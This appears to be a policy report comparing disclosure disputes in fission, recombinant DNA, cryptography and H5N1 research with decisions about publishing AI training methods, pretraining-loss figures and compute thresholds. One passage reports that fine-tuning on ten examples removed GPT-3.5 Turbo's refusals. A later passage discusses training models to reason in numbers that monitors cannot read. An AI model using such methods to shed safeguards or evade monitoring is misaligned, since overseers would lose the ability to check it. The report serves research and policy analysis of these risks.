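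The pause lasted until a meeting in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. According to Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, Berg chose the final list of about 150 scientists. Sixteen journalists also attended, on condition that they publish nothing until the meeting ended. On the last morning the participants argued over a statement the organisers had written overnight, and Berg called a vote as the lunch bell rang. One scientist protested that he could not support a statement without seeing its final wording, but only four or five people voted against it. The statement allowed most work to resume under precautions that increased with the risk. The next day a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, adopted it as interim rules for federally funded laboratories.

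Science for the People, an activist group, had argued in an open letter to the meeting that molecular biologists could not regulate themselves wisely and that the public must take part. The scientists never formally discussed the letter. Park and Thacher later argued in *Dealing With Experts* (1977), published in the group's magazine, that scientists' interests differed from the public's. The guest list probably limited the topics discussed as well as the interests represented. One French participant regretted that no ecologists with a global view had come. The geneticist George Church, who worked on recombinant DNA at Harvard in those years, says in The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* that the debate then was almost entirely about accidents and ignored deliberate misuse.

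In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the public took part in the dispute over Harvard's plan to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA research. After two crowded hearings in the summer of 1976, the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on the more dangerous experiments, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported. It also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a review board.

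In a letter to the council, published by the City of Cambridge (1976), Sullivan explained how he chose the members. He decided against a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because he thought the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the rest. He also rejected a panel of scientists, since the city faced the question because scientists disagreed, and he doubted he could find any without settled views. He picked eight residents, among them a former mayor, a structural engineer, a nurse and a hospital board's secretary. Two were doctors, but none worked on recombinant DNA.

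The board had to decide only whether the proposed research might harm public health in the city. It could hire consultants, ask for laboratory plans and get reports from the universities' safety committees. It heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. In January 1977 it unanimously recommended allowing the work under the NIH rules, with some extra conditions. The most important condition was that experiments in the city's higher-security laboratories use a weakened strain of *E. coli* that rarely survives outside a lab. Dalton reports in *DNA, Eventually* that George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, and Matthew Meselson, a biochemist who supported it, both praised the board's work. Meselson thought the extra precaution was stricter than necessary.

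The council adopted the recommendations in February after voting down a complete ban proposed by Mayor Alfred Vellucci. Dalton, in *City Council Approves DNA Research*, reported that the new law also created a five-member committee to oversee all such work in Cambridge. This wider oversight mattered because the NIH rules covered only government scientists and federally funded university scientists, not industry, as The Press' *One city’s concern* (1977) noted. The moratorium had lasted about seven months. It had little effect on Harvard, whose laboratory would not be ready before May, but MIT already had laboratories it could have used.

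NIH substantially relaxed its national rules at the end of 1978, after researchers had concluded by 1977 that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become dangerous. The feared epidemics never happened, and Cambridge became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. Its growth is evidence against the prediction that lay oversight would drive the science away, though none of this proves that the precautions were needed.

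### Cryptography

The US government had a near-monopoly on serious cryptography until 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over a line that anyone could tap. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, regarded the technique as classified, even though the two men had found it without seeing any classified material (Corrigan-Gibbs, 2014).

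In July 1977 an NSA employee, writing from his home address, warned the engineers' society that had published Hellman's papers that it might be breaking arms export law. The NSA's new director, Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, denied that the agency was behind the letter. Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal but told Hellman that the university could not keep him out of jail if a court found him guilty. That October Hellman presented his students' papers at a conference while they stood beside him on stage, and the government took no action.

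The US government also tried to control what researchers published through patent secrecy orders and grant reviews. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, describes a secrecy order sent to George Davida, an engineer at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, after his university applied for a patent on an encryption device. He faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed how the device worked. The order gave no justification, no end date and no way to appeal. The government withdrew it in June 1978 after protests and press coverage. The NSA also reviewed applications for research grants, and in 1980 it told the National Science Foundation that publishing the likely results of two projects would seriously harm national security. The foundation eventually funded both.

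Inman tried to get a law restricting publication, but Congress had no appetite for it. The American Council on Education then formed a nine-member study group, which included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's general counsel. It rejected compulsory review, partly because its members, who had no security clearances, could not tell how much secrecy was really necessary. They proposed a voluntary procedure instead:

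1. Authors send a paper to the NSA when they submit it to a journal.
2. The NSA returns it promptly and explains any changes it wants, as far as it can.
3. An author who disagrees can appeal to a panel of five, two of them named by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.
4. Neither the author nor the journal has to comply with the result.

Davida, a member of the group, cast the only dissenting vote. He feared that a voluntary system would become compulsory and doubted that anyone could separate basic research from knowledge of practical use against real codes. By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and raised concerns about two, which it resolved with the authors. Those figures may mean that few papers were dangerous, or that researchers did not submit the dangerous ones. The NSA worried most about a "blockbuster" paper slipping through. The scheme lasted about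 a decade and collapsed as commercial use of cryptography spread.

Hellman argued for publishing because businesses and citizens would soon depend on computers and would need good codes that the government was not going to supply. It also helped his case that the field had long held that a good code should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works, as long as the key is secret. Designers can therefore publish a code without weakening it, and users have reason to trust it if many skilled people try to break it and fail.

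The dispute over the Data Encryption Standard, a code that banks used widely, shows what can go wrong without this kind of scrutiny. The NSA privately pressed IBM, which had designed the code, to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they settled on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so an attacker had only 1/256 as many to try. Diffie and Hellman complained publicly that the key was too short, and Inman denied in 1979 that the agency had tampered with the standard. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a key in 56 hours.

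Inman later came to agree with much of Hellman's view and said that he would now push to get strong encryption into use quickly. He also thought that less foreign traffic had become unreadable than he had feared, because few people outside governments wanted encryption at first. Openness therefore did not do the damage the NSA had predicted, though this may be partly because demand grew slowly. The agency's own staff also benefited from the open literature. Schneier (2026), in *The Intersection of Encryption and AI*, reports that NSA cryptographers in the 1990s kept his textbook by their desks but were not allowed to cite it.

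### The statement of December 2026

Publishing a way to break a code that people already use is riskier than publishing a new code, because readers can attack before users have switched. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described attacks that its model Claude Mythos Preview had helped to find on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in use, so the company avoided that risk and could publish its findings for outsiders to check. The cryptographer Matthew Green pointed out in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that a complete attack like the one on HAWK is easy to check, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys.

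On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They withheld the methods and the exact dates of discovery, and did not say when they would publish them. They saw no immediate threat to the public and urged everyone to move to newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics. Both plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

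Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* reported that the NSA had already disclosed on 2 December that the discoveries existed and urged organisations to upgrade. The agency added that adversaries were already collecting encrypted messages to read later. Upgrading protects future messages, but only keeping the method secret can protect those that adversaries have already copied.

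There are good arguments for the companies' decision. People who run computer systems can act on the warning without knowing how the attack works, and a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. But the public has to trust two companies and the intelligence agencies on how serious the weaknesses are. It also has to trust the NSA not to exploit them while others upgrade, though the agency has an obvious motive to do so.

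It is also unclear who will control the research from here. The NSA had asked both companies to suspend it, according to a New York Times report cited in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* describes a narrower request, to leave such work to small teams that coordinate closely with the agency. The companies appear to be continuing, and in their statement they endorse the argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from finding the same things. That may well be right, but no legislature or court has examined it. Breit's committee had at least promised to publish the papers it held back.

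### H5N1 influenza

By 2011, H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it did not spread easily between people. That year, two NIH-funded teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, produced versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch and pass on flu much as humans do. They wanted to know whether the wild virus could start a pandemic and which mutations to watch for. Fouchier's team sent its paper to *Science* and Kawaoka's to *Nature*.

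In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts that advises the US government, recommended publishing the two papers' conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. The board could not enforce its recommendation. The journals were willing to consider cuts if the government could give the full papers to scientists and health officials who needed them, but the government had no system for this, and export and freedom-of-information laws made one hard to build. Fouchier had already presented his results at a conference in Malta that September, and reviewers had read both papers.

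In January 2012, flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on this kind of experiment, which they eventually extended to about a year. In February, participants at a World Health Organization meeting, most of them flu specialists, favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The American board met again in March, read revised versions and heard closed briefings. Fouchier explained that the ferrets infected through the air had not died of his virus, which early press reports had not made clear. The board then backed Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. One dissenter, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, complained to NIH that the organisers had arranged the meeting to produce that result. Both papers appeared within a few months, though Fouchier first had to get an export licence from the Dutch government.

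The public could comment in the press but had no part in either vote. The rules that followed moved the decision earlier. In March 2012 the US government told its agencies to review research they funded on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins if it involved any of seven kinds of experiment, such as making a microbe easier to transmit. In 2014 it stopped funding certain experiments on flu and two coronaviruses, and in 2017 it lifted the pause and required a special review before funding such work. It issued a broader policy in 2024, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace it and to suspend funding for dangerous experiments in the meantime. Reviewing a proposal makes more sense than censoring a finished paper, because by the time a paper is finished, the virus exists and several people know how to make it. But these reversals show that people can disagree for years about which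 proposals are too dangerous.

### How AI training compares

| Case | What misuse required | Available defence | Who already knew | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939–40 | Huge factories and a state's budget | Almost none | A few laboratories in several countries | Physicists and journal editors |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–77 | A biology laboratory, though most people feared accidents | Secure laboratories and weakened bacteria | Specialists in about a dozen countries | Scientists, then NIH and an elected city council |
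| Academic cryptography, 1977–82 | The ability to put a published code into use | Better codes for everyone | A few dozen researchers | Authors, with advice from the NSA |
| Weaknesses found with AI, 2026 | Probably a computer and the method | New standards, but slow adoption | Two companies and some officials | The companies, in consultation with the government |
| H5N1, 2011–12 | A skilled virology team | Vaccines, after months | Two teams, reviewers and some colleagues | Authors and journals, after an advisory vote |

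AI training is most like fission in the resources needed to use the knowledge. Only organisations with a lot of money and specialised chips can train a frontier model, so publishing a training method does not enable everybody to build one. But the barrier is much lower than it was for the bomb, since thousands of companies could afford what DeepSeek spent on R1.

Released weights are more like a virus sample, which the recipient can grow and pass on without repeating the original work. In the early 1970s NIH let one of its virologists, Andrew Lewis, require laboratories to sign an agreement on precautions before he sent them his hybrid viruses. According to Fredrickson, several researchers who signed did not keep to it. A developer who attaches conditions to downloadable weights relies on a similar promise.

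Cryptography is least useful as a guide to AI on questions of defence. When researchers find a weak code, people can usually identify which systems use it and what should replace it. A training method that makes a model better at programming helps both attackers and defenders of computer systems, and no single fix can address it. Giving defenders a head start works only if the developer knows what they will have to defend against. The developer may know this for a specific ability, such as breaking one kind of encryption, but usually won't for a general improvement in reasoning.

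The number of people who already know a method matters as much in AI as it did for Szilard. His scheme failed in 1939 because one capable group stayed out. A pact among frontier companies would have the same weakness, since an outsider could publish its own version of a method, as DeepSeek did after o1. Breit's solution is not available either, because AI developers can post papers on their own websites without asking an editor. Wallerstein thought the NSA's scheme suited cryptography because the field had a few dozen researchers and produced fewer than 100 papers a year, but AI researchers put out more than 100 papers a day.

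A more basic difference is that most of the scientists in these disputes wanted to publish, and the question was whether anyone should stop them. Frontier AI companies already withhold most of their methods for their own reasons. Reviewing papers before publication would therefore mainly restrict universities and open developers such as the K2 Team, and would have little effect on the companies with the strongest models. Attaching rules to research grants, as biology funders do, would also fail to reach those companies, because they raise their money from investors and customers.

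Cambridge is the closest model for getting information from a reluctant organisation. The city gave its review board power to request Harvard's laboratory plans and told the board what harm to look for, but did not ask Harvard to publish the plans. The board also had advantages that an equivalent for AI would lack. The laboratories were inside the city, and leading scientists argued both sides in public, whereas many of the people who best understand frontier training work for the companies and have promised to keep its details secret. The council's power still ended at the city limits. Councillor Barbara Ackerman remarked that if scientists couldn't do the research in their laboratories, they would do it in basements in Belmont, the next town. The research also stayed much the same during the board's review, which took about five months, but a frontier company might change its training method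 several times in that period.

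## Deciding whether to publish an AI training method

When researchers at an AI company find a better way to train models, the company normally decides by itself whether to disclose it. Its managers consider what rivals would gain, whether good researchers would leave a firm that never lets them publish, and sometimes how the method could be misused. The public also has a stake in all three, but its interests differ from the company's.

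### What publication does to a race

Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, addressed the question in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), soon after OpenAI launched with a promise to share its research. He listed several things a developer can be open about: source code, scientific findings, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. A developer could sensibly disclose some of these and withhold others.

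Bostrom thought openness mostly does good in the short term. An idea does not run out when more people use it, so publishing a method gives more people better and cheaper products than keeping it secret. Companies might invest less in research they can't keep to themselves, but many were publishing anyway, partly to attract researchers who wanted a reputation outside the firm.

He found the long term much harder to judge. Openness probably makes AI arrive sooner, and whether that is good depends on who you want to benefit. People alive today gain from speed, since some of them will die before a slower programme produces new medicines. For someone who gives equal weight to every future generation, a few years' delay matters little compared with whether advanced AI goes well at all.

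Openness also narrows the gap between the leading developer and the next. A company with a two-year lead can spend six months on safety and still finish first, but a company with a one-month lead can't. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at $1-e$, where $e$ measures the enmity between the teams.

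Suppose everyone knows the capabilities and the leader is ahead by $\Delta$. The second team can overtake by cutting its own safety to just under $s - \Delta$, which is then also what it can expect to gain. If it lets the leader win, it can expect $s(1-e)$. The leader therefore keeps its place only if

$$s(1-e) \ge s - \Delta, \quad \text{that is,} \quad s \le \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

With complete enmity ($e = 1$) and a lead of 0.4, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If publication halves the lead, the chance rises to 80%. The percentages are not realistic estimates, but the formula shows why the size of the lead matters and why it matters less when rivals dislike each other less.

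Teams in the model also generally take more risks when they know more about one another's capabilities, which is awkward for supporters of transparency. Bostrom therefore thought that openness about safety techniques and goals was probably good even in the long run, but that openness about code, science and possibly capabilities could make the race closer. However, the teams in the model cannot make agreements, and no government can impose a rule on them. Real companies might make agreements and real governments might impose rules, and both would need to know about capabilities to do so.

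### Why a training method is not like a software flaw

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe examined misuse rather than racing in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). Publication helps attackers to the extent that they can use the knowledge and would not have obtained it otherwise. It helps defenders if they also lacked the knowledge, if it brings more people to work on a protection, if an effective protection exists, and if that protection can reach everyone who needs it without too great a burden.

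A researcher who finds a software flaw usually reports it privately to the company that wrote the program, then publishes the details once a patch is out or a deadline has passed. Google's Project Zero team normally sets that deadline at 90 days. Disclosure of this kind tends to help defenders more than attackers because attackers may already know about the flaw, one company can repair it, and automatic updates deliver the repair to millions of machines. Shevlane and Dafoe argued that people in AI had borrowed the conclusion that disclosure usually favours defence without checking that these conditions held for AI research.

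Most of the considerations that guide the disclosure of software flaws don't apply to AI training methods. A better way of doing reinforcement learning leaves nothing to patch, and any harm comes months later, through models trained with it. A lone criminal can exploit a published software flaw in an afternoon, but only rival companies and governments can use a frontier pretraining recipe. The criminal benefits only if one of them later releases a model that is willing to help.

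Some papers about training resemble reports of a flaw. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that they could make OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo follow nearly any harmful instruction by training it further on ten examples, for less than $0.20. OpenAI could respond by screening the examples customers submit, but a company that had released a model's weights could do nothing about the copies already in circulation. A researcher deciding whether to publish the finding would therefore have had to consider that it would help defenders of one kind of product and attackers of another.

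### GPT-2, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1

In June 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models. OpenAI used it for its first GPT model within a year. Publishing such work was normal at the time, and few people asked whether Google should have kept the design to itself.

OpenAI broke with the custom in February 2019, when it published a paper on GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights, but released only the smallest of four versions and withheld the training data and code. It feared that people would use the larger versions to write fake news and spam. It released the next size in May, a larger one in August and the full model in November, studying the effects between releases. Researchers at Cornell found that readers gave text from the full model an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for a version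 half its size. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

By then the delay had lost much of its point. In August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent master's graduates of Brown University, had released their own full-size version, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They could do so because OpenAI had described the method and how it chose the data, which were web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. OpenAI had withheld the parts that were easiest to replace. It is hard to say whether the nine-month delay did any good, since the full model turned out to be less dangerous than OpenAI had feared.

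The GPT-4 report of March 2023 withheld much more. It ran to about 100 pages, many of them on examination results and safety tests, but gave no details of the model's size, hardware, training compute, data or training method. OpenAI cited both competition and safety, and outsiders could not tell how much of the decision was about safety. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, told The Verge that the company's earlier openness had been wrong. For GPT-2, OpenAI had given one main reason, the risk of misuse, and had been willing to test it and change course. It set no end date for the GPT-4 decision, but said it planned to show further details to third parties who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against scientific value.

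One chart in the report suggested a different kind of openness. It showed that OpenAI could forecast its models' progress, without revealing how much computing OpenAI had used. OpenAI had used much smaller models, trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computing, to predict how well GPT-4 would guess the next word in OpenAI's own computer code. The chart showed that the prediction was accurate, but its horizontal axis gave computing only as a fraction of GPT-4's.

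DeepSeek published a paper on its R1 model in January 2025 and made the weights downloadable, but it left out its training code, nearly all of its data and, at first, the cost. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that secrecy gives only temporary protection in a fast-moving field. DeepSeek also had less to lose by publishing than the leading companies did, because it was behind them.

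Other people got the basic idea working within days. Jiayi Pan and colleagues at Berkeley spent about $30 using reinforcement learning to teach a model with 3 billion weights to check and revise its answers in a number puzzle. A group at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology made a somewhat larger model better at mathematics with only 8,000 practice problems. Before the end of January, the AI company Hugging Face had started a public project called Open-R1 to rebuild the missing code and data.

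Matching DeepSeek's results at a larger scale took longer. A team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University applied the published algorithm to a model with 32 billion weights and scored 30% on AIME, where DeepSeek had reported 47% from the same starting model. Although the R1 paper disclosed much of its method, the team suspected that it had omitted important details. The team made four changes, including discarding questions that the model always or never answered correctly. After weeks of work, it reported a score of 50% in March 2025 and released its code and data.

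R1 then went through peer review at *Nature*, which is rare for a major language model. Eight outside experts reviewed the paper, and DeepSeek responded by adding information about its training data and the model's safety. The journal had no legal power over DeepSeek, but DeepSeek wanted the paper published there, and the journal could refuse.

### What laboratories still publish

Google has become more guarded too. The Washington Post reported in 2023 that Jeff Dean, who led its AI research, had told staff that February to share papers only after the work had gone into products. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a stricter review and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. One researcher told the newspaper they couldn't imagine the company publishing the transformer papers now. Another said managers had stopped a paper that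 compared Google's Gemini models unfavorably with their rivals. Using the rules this way is more worrying than using them to delay papers, because it hides faults from customers as well as methods from competitors.

The average score on Stanford's index of company transparency also fell, from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, though the researchers had changed some of the questions. Counting papers would be a poor way to measure the change, because a company can publish hundreds a year on weather forecasting, medicine and small experimental models without disclosing how it trains its best models.

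Publication matters to outsiders as well as competitors, because outsiders have relied on published methods to work out how fast AI is advancing and why. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* used results from 231 models to separate the effect of bigger training runs from the effect of better methods, and estimated that the computing needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one public training recipe and one public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained small models on the combinations. They found that better data had made training 12.0 times as efficient, while better model designs and training techniques had made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their 2019 dataset was OpenWebText, which Gokaslan and Cohen had made as a substitute for the dataset OpenAI refused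 to release.

But neither study could include methods that nobody has published. Patel and Han did not examine synthetic data, which developers now use widely, and they doubt that careful data selection matters as much for large models as for the small ones they trained.

In 2026 frontier companies began to publish more measurements of their work while keeping their methods private. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures for how much of its research AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates its computing power. OpenAI and Google have released data on how their own staff use AI. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses these data to attack popular forecasts of rapid progress. He argues that AI manages much shorter tasks inside these companies than the forecasts imply,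 and complains that he could hardly test the claim on Anthropic because it had released less detailed data. Whether or not he is right, Naam is the kind of uninvited critic Popper thought science needed, and he could make his argument without knowing the companies' training methods.

### OpenAI's record of its pretraining loss

The most informative of these measurements came on 22 November 2026, when OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. For every position in a text, a pretrained model gives each possible next token a probability. The loss depends on the probability it gave to the token that really came next, averaged over $N$ tokens that it did not see in training:

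$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

A model that was always certain and always right would have a loss of 0. One that gave the right token a probability of one half every time would have a loss of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. Researchers also use perplexity, which is $e^L$, where $L$ is the loss, so the loss is also called "log-perplexity". Perplexity can be read as the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.

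*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to solve open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. Each of these small increases came with abilities that the previous model lacked. Pachocki expects more new abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 but says he doesn't know what they will be.

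Two days later METR published an analysis. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, plotted the losses of 13 models against their release dates and fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Before that date the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and afterwards by about 0.156:

$$\frac{0.156}{0.022} \approx 7.1$$

OpenAI would have needed almost seven years to get from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 at the earlier rate, but would need less than a year at the later rate. METR left OpenAI's newest, unreleased model out of the calculation.

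On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, objected that METR had neglected a fairly dull explanation for the bend in the line. In gw's account, OpenAI struggled for two years to scale up its pretraining, then solved the problem and applied two years of human research all at once. OpenAI similarly credits the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing and only a smaller part to automation, though it adds that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. If gw is right, the sevenfold figure compares a period of catching up with a period of stagnation, and the faster rate may not last.

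There are doubts about the measurement as well. The text comes from OpenAI's own codebase, and there isn't much of it. Models may also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 200. If one divides it into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their average losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for such a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. That could have hidden some of the progress in 2024 and exaggerated the ratio, but it could hardly have produced a bend in 2026.

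The larger problem is that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning. On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published his company's own loss curve and compared loss with a broader index of what finished models can do. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
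| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Someone who watched only the loss would have missed the arrival of reasoning models and worried more about GPT-4.5 than about the more capable o3. Conversely, the sharp bend in OpenAI's loss does not appear in two indexes of capability. METR has suggested that this may be because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, but Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) notes that this is still a hypothesis.

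Even so, outsiders learned something important from the record. An official who reads it can see that OpenAI's pretraining changed pace in early 2026 and can ask the company why, in confidence if necessary. Rivals also learn how far ahead OpenAI is, though not how to catch up. Pachocki acknowledged this disadvantage but thought disclosure was worthwhile, because he wants developers to agree on limits that none will cross until they can monitor their models better.

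Other companies responded. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's text, with OpenAI's permission, and reported a loss of 0.819. Both companies divide text into tokens in the same way, so the two losses are directly comparable. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI work, suggested that other companies report loss per byte of text, which would remove the problem of differing tokenisation, and said that they would also need other test sets.

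People also pressed Anthropic to publish, and some suspected that the redacted parts of METR's report already contained Anthropic's figures. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that he was "responding in kind". The curve he published includes three models from August, September and November that Anthropic had not released to the public, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Within two weeks, one company's disclosure had prompted two more.

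In Armstrong's model, this exchange would be harmful because the teams now know more about who is ahead. Kaplan also doubts that a limit on loss alone would work. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, summarises two of his reasons: developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which is harder to align, and could use the waiting time to find better training methods. But the companies were at least using numbers to argue about a common limit, and everyone else could do the same.

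### A method that halves the cost of training

Suppose a laboratory finds a pretraining method that reaches the same loss with half the computing. Estimates of past progress suggest that the field as a whole takes roughly a year to achieve this. Patel and Han's figures multiply to an efficiency gain of about 44 times in six years, or one halving of the required computing every 13 months, while Epoch AI's estimate is one every eight months. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, volunteers made training 33 times as fast in about two years, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. That is about five halvings of training time, and it took 82 separate improvements.

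It has four main options:

| | Rivals | Safety researchers | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | Can adopt the method within months | Can test how it affects a model's behaviour | Gets cheaper AI and independent findings, but more groups can build powerful models |
| Publish only the size of the effect | Know that such a saving is possible | Know that stronger models will come sooner | Can ask whether existing rules still work |
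| Tell an authority | Learn nothing unless it leaks | Learn nothing unless the authority involves them | Depends on the authority's competence |
| Say nothing | Have to find it themselves | Learn nothing | Sees only the resulting models |

Whether full publication tightens the race depends on who finds the method. Suppose the leading company has four times as much computing as the next, a lead of two doublings, and a new method halves the computing that training needs. If the leader finds the method and keeps it secret, its lead grows to three doublings. If the second company finds it and keeps it secret, the lead shrinks to one. If either company publishes, both can use the method and the lead stays at two. Bostrom's worry about a tighter race therefore applies mainly to leaders. A follower that publishes, as DeepSeek did, may even give the leader more room to be careful, although the leader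 need not use it. Whoever publishes, a training run that used to cost $100 million now costs $50 million, so more organisations can afford one.

Publishing only the size of a method's effect reveals less than publishing the method, but it still helps other researchers, who search harder for a method once they know it exists. OpenAI's announcement of o1 may have spurred DeepSeek in this way. It can't have been DeepSeek's only guide, though, because seven months before o1 came out, DeepSeek had already published the algorithm it used.

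The laboratory would also have to say what it means by "half". The essay *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* reports that new algorithms save proportionally more as training runs grow, whereas Patel and Han suspect that some improvements in data save proportionally less. A useful statement would specify the size of the training runs compared, the text on which the laboratory measured the loss, and whether the finished models were equally capable after reinforcement learning. The claim is little more than advertising if the laboratory leaves out these details, and outsiders would still have to take it on trust if they were included.

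An authority that receives reports from several laboratories could put them together. If one laboratory has halved its costs with better data and another has done so with a better model design, the authority would know that anyone with both methods could probably train a model for a quarter of the cost, since Patel and Han found that gains of these two kinds were mostly independent. If three laboratories report the same method, the authority would know that keeping it secret protected very little, and could press them to publish. It would need staff who can recognise the same idea in differently worded reports, and it would hold secrets that would be very valuable to thieves.

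The laboratory's shareholders would probably prefer to keep the method secret, and a cautious leader could defend secrecy as a way to keep a lead that leaves time for safety work. The secret is unlikely to last long, because researchers change employers and rivals are looking for the same savings. Until it gets out, officials would be planning with the wrong estimates of training costs.

If a training method only saves money, the laboratory's best course is probably to announce immediately how much it saves, give the method to a competent authority, and publish it in full after about a year or once several rivals have it. By then secrecy would give the laboratory little advantage, and outside researchers could still make good use of the details.

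The decision about publishing changes if the method also makes models harder to monitor. For example, a developer might save computing by training a model to reason in internal numbers instead of words, and people could then no longer monitor the model by reading its reasoning. Kaplan already accepts that stronger pretrained models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Safety researchers would need to examine a model trained to reason in numbers before the laboratory relied on it, but they would not learn of the need from a press release about a 50% saving in computing.

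## Choosing which developers a law covers when training methods change

A law that makes AI developers disclose something has to define which developers it covers. Legislators in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have relied mainly on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A law that covered everyone who trains a model would burden students and hospitals along with OpenAI, and one that named particular training methods could go out of date within months. Training compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each of which is a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers.

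### Why legislators count computing

The law journal article *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives the main reasons for using a compute threshold. More computing tends to produce more capable models, and training a leading model requires a great deal of it. Developers can estimate the number of operations before training starts, and others can check it afterwards. Large training runs also cost so much that a high threshold leaves out small companies and university researchers, so the law doesn't need a special exemption for them.

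The advance estimate is especially useful because it lets a company find out whether a law will apply before it spends the money, and lets officials prepare for a model before anyone uses it. California's law takes advantage of this by covering a developer as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to be large enough.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds that large training runs are hard to hide because they need buildings full of chips and a lot of electricity. A company can also report its total compute without revealing its training method, which makes the test practical for a secretive industry. However, Ansari notes that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical way to verify them.

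### The tests in four laws

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. A model also qualifies if evaluations show that it has "high impact capabilities" or if the European Commission decides that it does (Caputo, 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*).

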